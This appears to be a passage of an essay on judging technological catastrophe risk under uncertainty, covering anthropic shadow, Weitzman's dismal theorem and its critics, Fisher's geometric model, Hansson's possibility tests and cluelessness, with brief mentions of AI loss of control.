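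Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half of the evidence. A long period of survival is itself a reason to think that deadly events are rare, and it cancels the supposed bias. Suppose people look back over eleven periods of a million years each and find one eruption. They compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption per period is 1/2 with the hypothesis that it is 1/11.

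- Surviving all eleven periods is about 281 times as likely if the chance is 1/11.
- Among planets whose people survived, a history with exactly one eruption is about 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2.
- Together, the evidence favours 1/11 by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1.

We get the same 72 to 1 if we ignore survival and treat the eruptions as tosses of a biased coin. According to Thomas, believers in the shadow have focused on the second step and neglected the first.

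The usual comparison is with a researcher who finds ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and wrongly concludes that the diet prevents fatal heart attacks. His sample can't show this because he looked only for people who had lived to 100. If he had picked ten people at random in their youth and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for the diet. Thomas thinks humanity is in relevantly the same position as a Martian who watches the earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen us die out and we could not, but both have the same evidence about volcanoes. *Against Anthropic Shadow* had already argued against the effect, though with less confidence. Thomas acknowledges that his full analysis depends on disputed choices about how to reason from one's own existence, but his basic point seems right, and the arithmetic above doesn't need those choices.

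The dispute has affected the assessment of particle colliders. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that colliders could not set off a collapse of the vacuum, which would destroy the earth, because cosmic rays had been striking the earth and moon with greater energy for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues argued that this survival is not reassuring, since nobody could have observed a collapse. If Thomas is right, the long survival is still evidence of safety. But the two kinds of collision must also be exchangeable, and they differ in one respect. Particles made by a cosmic ray usually fly off at great speed, whereas a collider can make some that move slowly enough for the earth to capture, so physicists had to examine that difference separately.

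Survivorship is therefore a weaker objection to the record than the growing power of technology. Thomas does not claim that we can learn much about new inventions from the record, and says that we have little evidence to help us judge the risk of a new kind of catastrophe.

### What near misses add

A simple count of the technologies humanity has survived, CFCs among them, doesn't show how close any of them came to causing disaster. Industry used chlorine in CFCs for reasons unrelated to its effect on ozone. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had based its products on bromine instead, he said, there could have been an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to understand it.

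However, near misses don't always raise the estimated risk. Suppose that in 80 years with nuclear weapons there has been no nuclear war between great powers, but there have been four near misses (the number is invented). If we count only the years without war, Laplace's rule gives a 1/82 chance of war in the next year, or 1.2 per cent. If we use the near misses, the chance of another crisis is 5/82, and the chance that it ends in war is 1/6, because none of the first four did. Multiplying these gives 1.0 per cent. The estimate is lower because each crisis is evidence that people can avert war, as well as evidence that the danger is real.

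The near misses make much more difference to someone who, like Haldane, starts by taking "never" seriously. From the count alone, he would put the chance of war next year at about 1 in 6,700. If he accepts that any of the four crises could have ended in war, he has to give up "never", and his estimate returns to about 1 per cent. This depends on how close the crises really came to war, and the closeness of near misses is often disputed. Ćirković and colleagues write that the eruption of Toba in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago, may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, but later excavations in India and South Africa suggest that people there survived it fairly well.

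How far the record should lower an estimate of risk depends mostly on how closely the new technology resembles the old ones. Suppose the arguments about a technology, taken alone, lead someone to put the chance of disaster at 20 per cent. If he thinks there is an even chance that it is just another invention, to which the figure of 1/102 applies, his overall estimate is about 10 per cent. If he is 90 per cent sure that it is, his estimate is about 3 per cent, and he has to be almost certain to get down to 1 per cent. Even then the estimate is not zero, because we would probably also see a hundred survivals if the risk were one in a thousand each time.

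## When does greater uncertainty mean greater expected harm?

The record of earlier technologies gives at best a rough idea of how likely disaster is. Greater uncertainty about what a technology will do raises its expected harm only under certain conditions, most of which can be stated exactly. Some people argue that the uncertainty is itself bad news because it raises expected harm. If it always did, that would supply the premise missing from the argument for alarm.

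### When damage accelerates

Suppose the damage from some effect is the square of its severity, so that doubling the severity quadruples the damage. A severity that is certain to be 2 then causes 4 units of damage. If the severity is equally likely to be 0 or 4, its average is still 2, but the expected damage is 8, the average of 0 and 16. The uncertainty doubles the expected damage because the bad case causes 12 more units of damage than the certain case, while the good case causes only 4 fewer.

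When damage is the square of severity, there is an exact formula:

expected damage = (mean severity)² + variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example this is 4 + 4. The general result is Jensen's inequality, after the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen. If a damage curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, the average damage is greater than the damage at the average severity. Many harms are like this. Most people can lose a tenth of their blood without much trouble, but losing half of it can kill them.

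Damage can't accelerate for ever, though, because a town can't lose more than all its houses. Suppose the loss in the example is capped at 5. The certain severity of 2 still causes a loss of 4, but the even chance of 0 or 4 now causes an average loss of only 2.5, so the uncertainty reduces the expected damage. More uncertainty raises expected damage where the damage curve gets steeper and lowers it where the curve flattens out. If somebody is already sure that a technology will destroy nearly everything, any doubt about that lowers the damage they should expect.

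### Thresholds

Some harms happen all at once, as when a dam bursts. Suppose that disaster follows if an effect is greater than 3, and that our beliefs about the effect form a normal distribution (the bell curve). The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how spread out the curve is. The probability of disaster is then:

| Mean effect | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
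|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 4 | 84% | 69% |

If the mean is 0, we expect to be safe, and doubling the spread makes disaster about fifty times as likely. If the mean is 4, we expect disaster, and doubling the spread makes it less likely. Greater uncertainty therefore raises an optimist's estimate of the risk and lowers a pessimist's. In this model, if Cowen and Yudkowsky both became less sure of their views about AI, Cowen's probability of extinction would rise and Yudkowsky's would fall.

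In both rows the probability approaches 50 per cent as the spread grows, but only because every outcome above 3 counts as a disaster. If only outcomes between 3 and 5 were disastrous and the mean were 0, the probability of disaster would be about 6 per cent for a standard deviation of 2 and 4 per cent for a standard deviation of 20. So we can't get a probability from ignorance this way either, because the answer depends on which outcomes are disastrous.

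### Uncertainty about the climate

In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (2014), Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues applied this reasoning to the argument that uncertainty is a reason not to cut emissions. They kept the mean of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, at 3 degrees and raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5, using a distribution with a long upper tail. The probability of more than 5 degrees of warming rose from 0.06 per cent to 14.5 per cent.

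The probability of less than 2 degrees also rose, from 0.9 to 42.5 per cent. With damage equal to the square of the warming, the average damage still rose from 9.27 to 14.83, because the very hot cases added far more damage than the mild ones removed. With a less simple damage formula, which they quote and which the economist William Nordhaus has used, the expected damage slightly more than doubles.

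The threshold matters here too. In the same simulation, the probability of more than 3 degrees of warming fell from about 46 to 37 per cent as uncertainty increased. Someone who thought that 3 degrees was the point of no return, and that further warming made no difference, should have found this reassuring. Economists' damage curves don't flatten in the relevant range, so this is a weak objection to the climate result. It would be a stronger objection for a technology whose damage curve nobody has estimated.

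The result also depends on holding the mean fixed. This is the right way to isolate the effect of uncertainty, and it is conservative because, with this distribution, the most likely value falls as the spread grows. But people who discover that they know less than they thought may also have to raise or lower their best estimate. The theorem applies only to comparisons between people with the same best estimate, so it does not cover someone who says that nobody can predict anything and therefore gives no estimate.

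Lewandowsky and colleagues extend the argument to disagreement among experts. They suppose that experts give an average probability of 20 per cent for passing a certain temperature, and show that the more the experts disagree, the more of them give a very high probability. More of them also give a very low one. If we trust the experts equally, our own probability stays at 20 per cent however much they disagree, so the expected harm from passing that temperature stays the same too. Disagreement can still matter to someone who wants to guard against the worst estimate.

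Their sea-level example is more convincing. If the sea is expected to rise by half a metre, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, a town has to raise its dikes by about a metre to keep the expected number of floods the same. This doesn't depend on how much a flood costs. In the standard model of storm surges, the number of floods grows exponentially as the sea rises, so it is itself a convex function of sea level.

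In the second part of the article, Lewandowsky and colleagues find that greater uncertainty also makes emission cuts more likely to fail to keep warming below a target such as 2 degrees. The cuts still help, because they reduce the most expensive part of the warming, but a town that has paid for them may also need the higher dikes.

### The dismal theorem

In these examples we know how uncertain we are. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman (2009) studied the case where we don't in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, and proved what he called the "dismal theorem". Roughly, if a loss has no upper limit and we have to learn the spread of outcomes from experience, the expected loss has no upper limit either.

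The proof depends on the difference between thin and fat tails. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls at least exponentially fast as they get more extreme, as it does in the normal distribution. If the probability falls more slowly, the tail is fat.

1. Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, as a multiple of today's and after subtracting the damage from warming. Let y be its natural logarithm. Today's level is y = 0, and each step of 1 downwards divides consumption by about 2.7.
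2. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. Weitzman takes its worth to be C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a common choice, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. Written in terms of y, the worth is e^(−ηy), which grows exponentially as y falls.
3. Suppose that y has a normal distribution with a known mean m and a known standard deviation s. Its tail shrinks faster than the worth grows, so the expected worth of an extra unit is finite. It equals e^(−ηm + η²s²/2).
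4. Now suppose that we don't know s and have to estimate it from n observations. Each possible s gives a different bell curve, and our forecast is the average of these curves, weighted by how plausible each one is. A few of them are very wide, and far from the mean they contribute nearly all the probability. The average is a Student's t distribution, whose tail shrinks only like |y|^(−(n + k)), where k stands for the strength of our prior knowledge.
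5. To find the expected worth, we multiply probability by worth and add up over all values of y. Far down the bad tail the product behaves like |y|^(−(n + k)) × e^(η|y|). Exponential growth eventually overtakes any power, so the total is infinite.

With η = 2 and n + k = 10, the product in step 5 is about 0.002 at y = −5, 0.05 at y = −10 and 23,000 at y = −20. With more data, the product would start growing at a more negative y, but it would still grow without limit. Strictly, the value of one extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite. If η is greater than 1, a similar calculation gives an infinite expected loss of welfare.

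The t distribution is symmetrical, so wonderful futures are as probable as terrible ones. They don't offset each other because of step 2. With η = 2, welfare is −1/C, which is −1 today, −2 if consumption halves and never more than 0 however rich people become. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise welfare by only 1, the same amount that halving consumption would lower it. This may be a reasonable view of what matters, but it is a judgment about values, and the result depends on it as much as on our ignorance.

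To avoid an infinite answer, which would mean spending everything on the climate, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption below which everyone dies. He derives this level from the price people put on avoiding death. For one person, that price is roughly 100 times a year's consumption, and for a whole civilisation it is presumably much more. He calculates that if it is 1,000 times, and a life-ending catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 per cent, people should give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to prevent it. If it is 100 times, the same formula gives 33 per cent. Weitzman's point is that the infinity is easy to remove, but the answer then depends heavily on a price nobody knows.

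### Nordhaus's and Pindyck's replies

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, developed this reply by imagining an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay even if the probability of a collision is one in 10^1,000,000. No society behaves like this, and it is hard to see why one should.

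He also shows that a fat tail isn't enough to make the loss infinite. Suppose the probability density of consumption c shrinks like c^k as c approaches zero, while the value of an extra unit grows like c^(−η). The expected value of an extra unit is then finite if η is less than k + 1. Weitzman gets an infinite answer for every positive η because he puts the fat tail on the logarithm of consumption, which makes consumption near zero far more probable.

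To see which tail is realistic, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1 per cent of cases. He estimated values of k between about 2.3 and 4.5, depending on which disasters he included. With k at 3, η would have to be at least 4 for an infinite result, and he considers this more risk aversion than people normally show. But each of these countries could trade with a world that had not collapsed, so the data provide little evidence about a catastrophe that affects every country at once, the kind Weitzman had in mind.

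Nordhaus thinks that physics and the history of the climate also limit the possible warming. He derives an upper limit on climate sensitivity of about 12 degrees from 400,000 years of Antarctic ice. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered that a limit on temperature isn't enough, because we know so little about the damage at high temperatures. Nordhaus's model projected a loss of 19 per cent of output at 10 degrees, but that figure comes from extending a curve that economists had fitted to the damage from small amounts of warming, and other curves fit that damage just as well. Weitzman added that Nordhaus's models use the same utility function that Nordhaus criticises for producing extreme results.

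The theorem also leaves out how much any policy would reduce the risk. Nordhaus points out that if nothing we do can prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect our choice, however large the expected loss. With a new technology, we would need to know how much a ban or a delay would reduce the extreme harms.

The MIT economist Robert Pindyck concentrated on step 2. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that an extra unit of consumption becomes very valuable when people have almost nothing, but denies that its value is ever infinite. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of warming, both with about a 10 per cent probability of more than 4.5 degrees. Consumption is 1/(1 + T) when the warming is T degrees, so 10 degrees destroys 91 per cent of it. He then assumes that the worth of an extra unit stops rising at some temperature.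 With η = 2, his formulas give these expected values:

| Worth of an extra unit stops rising at | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10 degrees | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 degrees | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| never | 13 | infinite |

If the worth stops rising at 6 degrees, the case for action is stronger with the thin tail than with the fat one. The thin-tailed distribution gives moderate warming more probability (a 22 per cent chance of more than 3 degrees, against 16 per cent with the fat tail), and the cap makes moderate cases count for more. So a fat tail isn't necessarily worse, because expected harm depends on the whole distribution and on how bad each outcome is.

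Pindyck adds that climate change isn't the only possible catastrophe. If there are twelve, and we would pay 10 per cent of national income to prevent each one if it were the only one, the total is 120 per cent, more than we have. An argument that seems to justify almost any sacrifice to prevent one disaster therefore helps little in deciding how to divide money among several.

These replies dispose of the infinite loss, but not of Weitzman's concern about extreme outcomes. Nordhaus and Pindyck both agree that analysts should pay close attention to such outcomes, and neither claims to know how probable they are. When the loss could be enormous and the data are few, the expected loss may depend mainly on assumptions about events that nobody has observed, in which case a low estimate deserves as little confidence as a high one.

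Weitzman didn't apply the theorem to every feared technology. He lists biotechnology, nanotechnology and runaway computer systems among possible catastrophes, but says none of them worries him as much as the climate, though he admits this may be little more than intuition. In the case of genetically modified crops, he argues that wild plants have already undergone countless mutations and the survivors are very well adapted, so a gene chosen to suit farmers is unlikely to help a plant spread in the wild.

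### Disturbing a well-adjusted system

People more often use the idea that nature is well adapted as a reason for alarm. They argue that if a system already works well, a large change not designed with the whole system in mind will probably make it worse. This would let someone predict harm without predicting its form.

In 1930 the British statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher gave a geometric model of why this should be so. He represented an organism as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its traits. Somewhere in the space is the best possible combination, at a distance z. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and is an improvement if it ends up closer to the best point. With a large number n of traits, the probability of this is approximately

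1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is less than x.

If an organism has 100 traits, a random change equal in size to 2 per cent of its distance from the best combination of traits improves it 46 per cent of the time. A change of 20 per cent of that distance improves it 16 per cent of the time, and a change of 60 per cent does so about once in 700 times. Fisher compared this to focusing a microscope. If the image is nearly sharp, a tiny random turn of the knob is about as likely to help as to hurt, but a large one will almost certainly blur it.

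The model shows that the argument for alarm assumes the system is close to its best state, the change is large and its direction is random. If the organism in the example were ten times as far from its best state, the same step would help 38 per cent of the time instead of once in 700 times. In 1800 about four in ten of the world's children died before they were five. A society like that is far from its best state, so even a large random change might have had a fair chance of improving it.

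The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned the idea into a practical test in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), an essay on human enhancement. They recommend asking why a proposed improvement to the human body hasn't already evolved. The reason may be that conditions have changed, as they have for people whose appetite evolved when food was scarce. Natural selection may have worked against the change because it leads to fewer descendants, as contraception does, even though we want it. Or evolution may have been unable to produce it, as with a titanium hip. If no such explanation applies, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback.

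This is a better guide than a general fear of disturbance, because we can also use it to decide when to go ahead. But it applies only where a process has tested many alternatives over a long time, as evolution has for the liver. Nothing comparable has tested our labour markets or schools, although customs that have lasted for centuries may have survived a weaker test.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) makes the related argument that a good future depends on many separate things we care about, and that leaving out even one could remove nearly all the value. For example, a powerful AI that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one excellent experience repeated over and over. In Fisher's terms, there are many dimensions, and a miss in any of them is disastrous.

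The example is persuasive for an AI that reshapes everything to fit a fixed goal and that nobody can correct. It is much less persuasive for ordinary technologies, which change only some things and leave people able to complain about the results. It also depends on the disputed claim that the AI's goals would differ from ours.

The main objection to all of these comparisons is that technologies aren't random mutations. Engineers try to make things that work, buyers choose among them, and both give up on most of the failures. Even in biology, the changes that spread aren't a random sample of those that occur. The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that chance often eliminates small improvements before they spread, so the mutations that last tend to be larger than Fisher's model suggests. An argument based on how many possible changes are bad has the same weakness as the counting arguments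 about AI, because it leaves out how actual changes come about.

However, makers and users select only for effects that they notice and care about. They chose leaded petrol and CFCs for how these worked in engines and refrigerators, not for their effects on children's brains or the ozone layer. For such side effects, a new product is much closer to a random step, and if the system it disturbs is well adjusted, Fisher's model gives some reason to expect harm. Quiggin allows for a similar difference between systems in *Complexity, Climate Change and the Precautionary Principle*. He thinks most surprises in environmental health are unfavourable, but that surprises in some other systems may be favourable. The argument for alarm is therefore strongest for side effects that appear late or fall on people who had no part in choosing the product.

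Uncertainty can also be valuable when people can keep good technologies and abandon bad ones. Suppose a technology's effect x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, good effects are worth x, and people can abandon the technology without loss if its effect is bad. Its expected value is then about 0.4σ, so doubling the uncertainty doubles the expected benefit. Benefits are convex here for the same reason damage was convex in the first example. Investors who back many new companies rely on this because they can lose only what they put in, and a single success may repay them many times over.

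Now suppose that bad effects do x² of harm, and that people can't stop them one time in five. The expected value becomes 0.4σ − 0.1σ², which is 0.3 when σ is 1, 0.4 when σ is 2, 0 when σ is 4 and −1.2 when σ is 6. The same increase in uncertainty can be good or bad, depending on how much there was to begin with. If good effects were also worth x², the expected value would be 0.4σ², and more uncertainty would always be better.

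## Do unknown benefits cancel unknown harms?

Some of the effects that nobody can foresee are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel, but others do not. If they all cancelled, we could decide about a technology from the effects we do foresee, and the arguments for reassurance and for alarm would both fail, because both rely on what is unknown.

### Arguments from a bare possibility

A mere possibility argument, in Hansson's sense, has the form "A can lead to B, B would be bad, so we should not do A." In the positive version, B would be good, so we should do A. People use both versions in debates about nanotechnology, often because they know too little to argue in any other way.

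Some of these arguments are good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a pistol, holds it to his head and means to pull the trigger for fun. Somebody warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think that it is, but he should still put it down, because he gives up only a moment's amusement. Suppose instead that somebody wants to stop research on the drug-carrying nanodevices because they might turn out to be toxic after many years of use. This argument is much less persuasive, because the devices might also cure diseases better than present treatments do.

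Mere possibilities are also too easy to find. Almost anything we do could start a quarrel that ends in a war, but so could doing something else. Hansson thinks we should usually ignore such a possibility unless we have some reason to connect it with one option more than with the others. He warns against considering only the possibilities that somebody happens to have mentioned, and against picking the ones that suit a view we already hold. He proposes two tests to guard against these mistakes.

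In the test of alternative effects, we look for an opposite effect of the same technology. An argument against a technology fails if the technology could also lead to a good outcome that is no less plausible than the bad one, and if bringing about the good outcome is at least as urgent as preventing the bad one. Hansson's example is a flying robot the size of an insect, which armies might use for attacks. They might also use it for spying, and if countries know more about each other's forces, war may become less likely. An opponent can answer that terrorists could use the robots too, and a supporter can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson doesn't say which side is right, but both have had to state their assumptions.

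An argument against a technology fails the test of alternative causes if the feared outcome, or one at least as bad, is no less plausible without the technology. Some critics fear a "nano divide" between people who have nanotechnology and people who don't. Hansson replies that any useful new technology will probably create such a divide, including whichever one is funded instead of nanotechnology. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might give us cheap desalination, but so might biotechnology, and until somebody can outline how either would do it, desalination is at most an argument for research in general.

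An argument that fails one of these tests doesn't become an argument for the other side. Hansson acknowledges in a note that if the good and bad outcomes are equally urgent, the test removes an objection to the technology without supporting it. He also counts two outcomes as equally plausible for this test when we can't tell which is more plausible. So the tests can show that the mere possibility of harm doesn't settle the matter, but they can't show that the unknown harms and benefits are equal.

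### From possibilities to a decision

In 2011 Hansson made the two tests part of a procedure with five steps:

1. Look for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Have scientists examine them, since they may be able to refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the two tests.
4. Judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, by asking whether the effects would be new, whether they would have any limit in space or time, and whether they would interfere with complex systems.
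5. Use "hypothetical retrospection", described below, to find a course of action that people will be able to defend afterwards.

The second step guards against introducing something as a possibility and then treating it as a fact, a habit that the philosopher Nordmann (2007) criticises in *If and Then*. It is reasonable to say that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but not that anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing is complicit in murder. Nordmann adds that ethical concern is scarce, and that people who direct it at incredible futures neglect the technologies already changing their lives. But sometimes scientists can't yet tell an incredible future from a real one, as with CFCs in 1928.

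The fourth step would have helped more with CFCs. They were new substances that spread through the whole atmosphere and stayed there for decades, and the upper atmosphere is a complex system. Someone could have known most of this without knowing what chlorine does to ozone. However, the eradication of smallpox was also new, worldwide and permanent, and it did enormous good. Novelty and lack of limits mean that an effect could be large and hard to reverse, which is a reason to investigate further, but the effect could still be good or bad. Interfering with a complex system gives some reason to expect harm if the system is already well adjusted, as in Fisher's model.

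*Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson 2007) describes the final step. Before deciding, we imagine looking back on the decision from various possible futures, and judge it by our present values and by what we knew when we made it. Suppose a factory owner puts an expensive fire alarm in a temporary building. If it never goes off, he can still defend the purchase, because there might have been a fire. If there is a fire, he may wish he had bought sprinklers, which work better but cost far more. He can still defend not buying them, since a fire was unlikely and he needed the money elsewhere.

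This is different from trying to avoid regret. Somebody who turned down shares in a risky company may regret it when the price soars, although refusing was sensible given what he knew. Hansson's rule of thumb is to find out, for each option, when it would be most difficult to defend. If one option is acceptable from every viewpoint, we should choose it. Otherwise, let f(a, v) be how seriously option a violates moral requirements as seen from viewpoint v. We then choose the option for which the highest value of f is lowest. With invented scores, the choice about the nanodevice might look like this:

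| Option | Hardest to defend if | f |
|---|---|---|
| License it for everyone now | thousands of patients have liver failure and nobody ran a long trial | 8 |
| Ban it | it was safe, and patients died whom it would have cured | 6 |
| License it only for patients with no other treatment, and follow them for decades | it harmed some of those patients | 2 |

The third option scores best because those patients had the most to gain and their doctors were watching for harm. The scores are moral judgments, and people who disagree about the device will probably disagree about them too. Hansson describes his proposal as a framework for argument, not a complete moral theory. His evidence that we need such a framework is that companies hardly ever defend an accident as part of a policy that was beneficial overall. But companies may avoid that defence only because it sounds callous, which wouldn't make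 it wrong.

Hypothetical retrospection is more useful for unforeseen consequences than it first appears. We can't imagine looking back on a particular harm that nobody has thought of, but we can imagine an inquiry into such a harm and ask whether we could tell the investigators that somebody had been looking for unexpected effects and had the power to withdraw the device.

### When the whole future counts

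Hansson expects that we will seldom need to look far ahead, because the differences in value between options generally shrink as their effects become more uncertain. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that those distant differences are enormous, and that this is a serious problem for anyone who judges actions by their consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) set out the reasoning. Many actions affect who will be born, even if only by changing when people meet. Each new person affects others in turn, for as long as there are people. The consequences we can foresee are therefore a tiny part of the total, and we have no idea whether the rest is good or bad.

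In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) describes a priest in the German city of Passau who reported that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, had as a boy saved another boy from drowning in the Danube. According to Kühberger, the other boy was Adolf Hitler. If the story is true, a good deed had terrible consequences that nobody could have foreseen at the time.

Unforeseen effects don't cancel just because there are many of them, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves shows in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose each effect is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, independently of the others. The average size of the total, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8√n after n effects. That is 8 after 100 effects and 800 after a million, so the total tends to get further from zero. According to Greaves, Tyler Cowen had answered the problem in 2006 by accepting that effects cancel when there are many of them,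 at least for "big" actions.

Greaves argues that what cancels is the expected value. If we go ahead with an action, let p be the probability of an effect worth V, and if we hold back, let q be the probability of the same effect. The effect then changes the comparison by

(p − q) × V.

Helping an old woman across the road might have a one in a million chance of leading, through a series of delays and meetings, to the birth of a tyrant who kills 10 million people. That is an expected loss of 10 lives. But not helping her could lead to his birth in the same way, so the two probabilities are equal and the difference in expected deaths is zero.

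Lenman objected that this relies on the principle of indifference. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle fails, as the cube factory shows, but thinks some restricted version must be right, because doctors and scientists could hardly reason without one. A restricted version is plausible here because the two stories are exact counterparts. However we divide up the ways helping could produce a tyrant, we can divide up the ways not helping could produce him to match, so the answer doesn't depend on how we list the possibilities.

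A good effect of a technology cancels a bad effect of the same technology only if the two are equally probable and equally large. People who say that the unknown could as easily be good as bad are usually comparing effects of this kind, and they usually compare only the probabilities.

### Reasons that are hard to weigh

Greaves calls the problem "complex" when we have some reason to think that the unforeseen effects of one option will tend to be better, some reason to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is giving money for bed nets that protect children from malaria. The nets save lives, but the evidence is unclear about whether they raise or lower the population in the long run, and people disagree about whether a larger population would be good. Foreign charities may also weaken the demand for governments to provide health care. The arguments on the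 two sides differ, so no symmetry justifies treating p and q as equal.

Mogensen takes this further by comparing the nets with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a special experience. He cites a 2018 estimate that the malaria charity saved a young child's life for about $4,500. Suppose, with invented figures, that the nets are better by 1 unit if we count only the direct effects, and that the difference in indirect effects could reasonably have an expected value anywhere from −100 to +100. The total difference then ranges from −99 to +101. If the nets' direct advantage were ten times as large, the total would still range from −90 to +110. Mogensen represents this uncertainty by a set of probabilities, and considers a rule on which we must prefer an option only if every probability in the set gives it the higher expected value. On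 that rule, someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer either charity, but can't say that the two are equally good.

Greaves is less sure that the problem is so serious. Choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people live with making such choices somewhat arbitrarily. Either they should be more troubled by these choices, or people who worry about charities should be less troubled. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she thinks. But even if the boundary is unclear, a story with an exact counterpart differs greatly from a dispute about population.

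### Outcomes nobody has thought of

In these examples we can at least describe what might happen. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem is deeper because we can't describe many of the outcomes that matter, and can describe others only vaguely. He calls this "unawareness". In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he argues that we need a version of expected value that includes such outcomes, and that we can't use it to rank any two courses of action.

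*Cluelessness* (2026), his summary of the argument, sets out three premises. The first is that to prefer one action on impartial grounds, we need some reason to think that an ideal reasoner who could add up all the consequences, everywhere and forever, would give it the higher expected value. The second is that we have no such reason if our picture of the consequences is too coarse, and the third is that it is too coarse. He concludes that we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

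DiGiovanni rejects the idea that the outcomes we haven't thought of cancel, because discovering a new possibility should also change our view of what else we may have missed, which breaks the symmetry. For example, once chemists knew what CFCs could do to ozone, they had reason to suspect other stable gases too. This objection is weak by itself. Before a discovery is made, it could equally turn out to reveal a harm or a benefit, just as a coin has equal chances before it lands. In a reply to readers, DiGiovanni argues more strongly that we already have evidence about the bias in our estimates, but it points in various directions and we don't know how to combine it. The possibilities that occur to people are not a random sample. Hansson (2010), in *Quelle démarche adopter, face à l'incertitude*, observes that the inventors of the internet seem not to have foreseen how people would abuse it.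 Critics of a technology may likewise overlook its uses. If we can't tell which of these biases is stronger, we have a complex case again.

A common answer is that we should use our best guess, because we have to choose even if we refuse to compare the options. Some critics add that forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so their guesses about which action is better are probably worth something too. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to choose one option over another, and that nobody has tested our guesses about the total consequences of anything. He is right that the evidence from forecasting is thin here, since even Tetlock's 25-year forecasts were about named events, not whether the world was better off.

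We might not need to imagine the ideal reasoner's full calculation. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, written for an August 2026 EA Forum debate week on the argument, points out that we can sometimes infer a better-informed judge's verdict indirectly. A patient can be fairly sure which drug a specialist would choose without following the specialist's reasoning. But the patient can rely on the records of earlier specialists, whereas no such records exist for judges of the whole future.

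Another answer is to set aside whatever we can't compare and decide on the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues including DiGiovanni, develops this approach. In the malaria example, we would ignore the effects on population and politics and count the children's lives, as most people would anyway. But the result can depend on how we group the effects. Suppose a technology is worth +10 to patients, −2 to consumers and anything from −30 to +20 to workers. If we set aside only the workers, the total is +8 and we go ahead. If we treat patients and workers as one group, the effect on that group ranges from −20 to +30, so we set the whole group aside. That leaves only the −2 for consumers, and we hold back. Anyone who uses this method needs a reason to prefer one grouping.

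These doubts matter most to people who try to count everyone's interests for all time. DiGiovanni says that honesty and compassion can still guide us if his argument is right. A regulator deciding whether to license a nanodevice also has a narrower task, protecting patients, and can compare the options by that standard even if no one can predict their effects in a thousand years. But if a technology could transform society within decades, the complex effects may occur within the regulator's lifetime.

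### Which effects of a technology cancel?

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let companies build a much more powerful AI system now or make them wait. We can compare some of the possible effects of going ahead with what might happen otherwise:

| Possible effect of going ahead | What might happen otherwise | Does it cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Different people meet, and a tyrant is born | Waiting could lead to his birth in the same way | Yes |
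| Gaps between rich and poor widen | Any valuable new technology could widen them | Yes, unless AI widens them more |
| The system finds a cure for dementia | Other research might find one | Yes, unless AI is a better way to look |
| Criminals use the system to break into computers | Defenders who lack the system leave flaws unrepaired | No |
| People lose control of the system and it kills everyone | A pandemic that AI could have stopped kills everyone | No |

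In the second and third rows, the effect counts only if we have a specific reason to connect it with AI. There may well be one, since a machine that could do most jobs might widen the gap between owners and workers more than earlier inventions did. But somebody would have to argue for that, because the mere possibility of inequality is not enough.

The effects on computer security do not cancel, because attackers and defenders would benefit for different reasons. Attackers need to find only one flaw, whereas defenders have to repair them all. But defenders can search their own software before anyone else sees it. Either advantage could be larger, and we can't tell which just by noting that each side has one.

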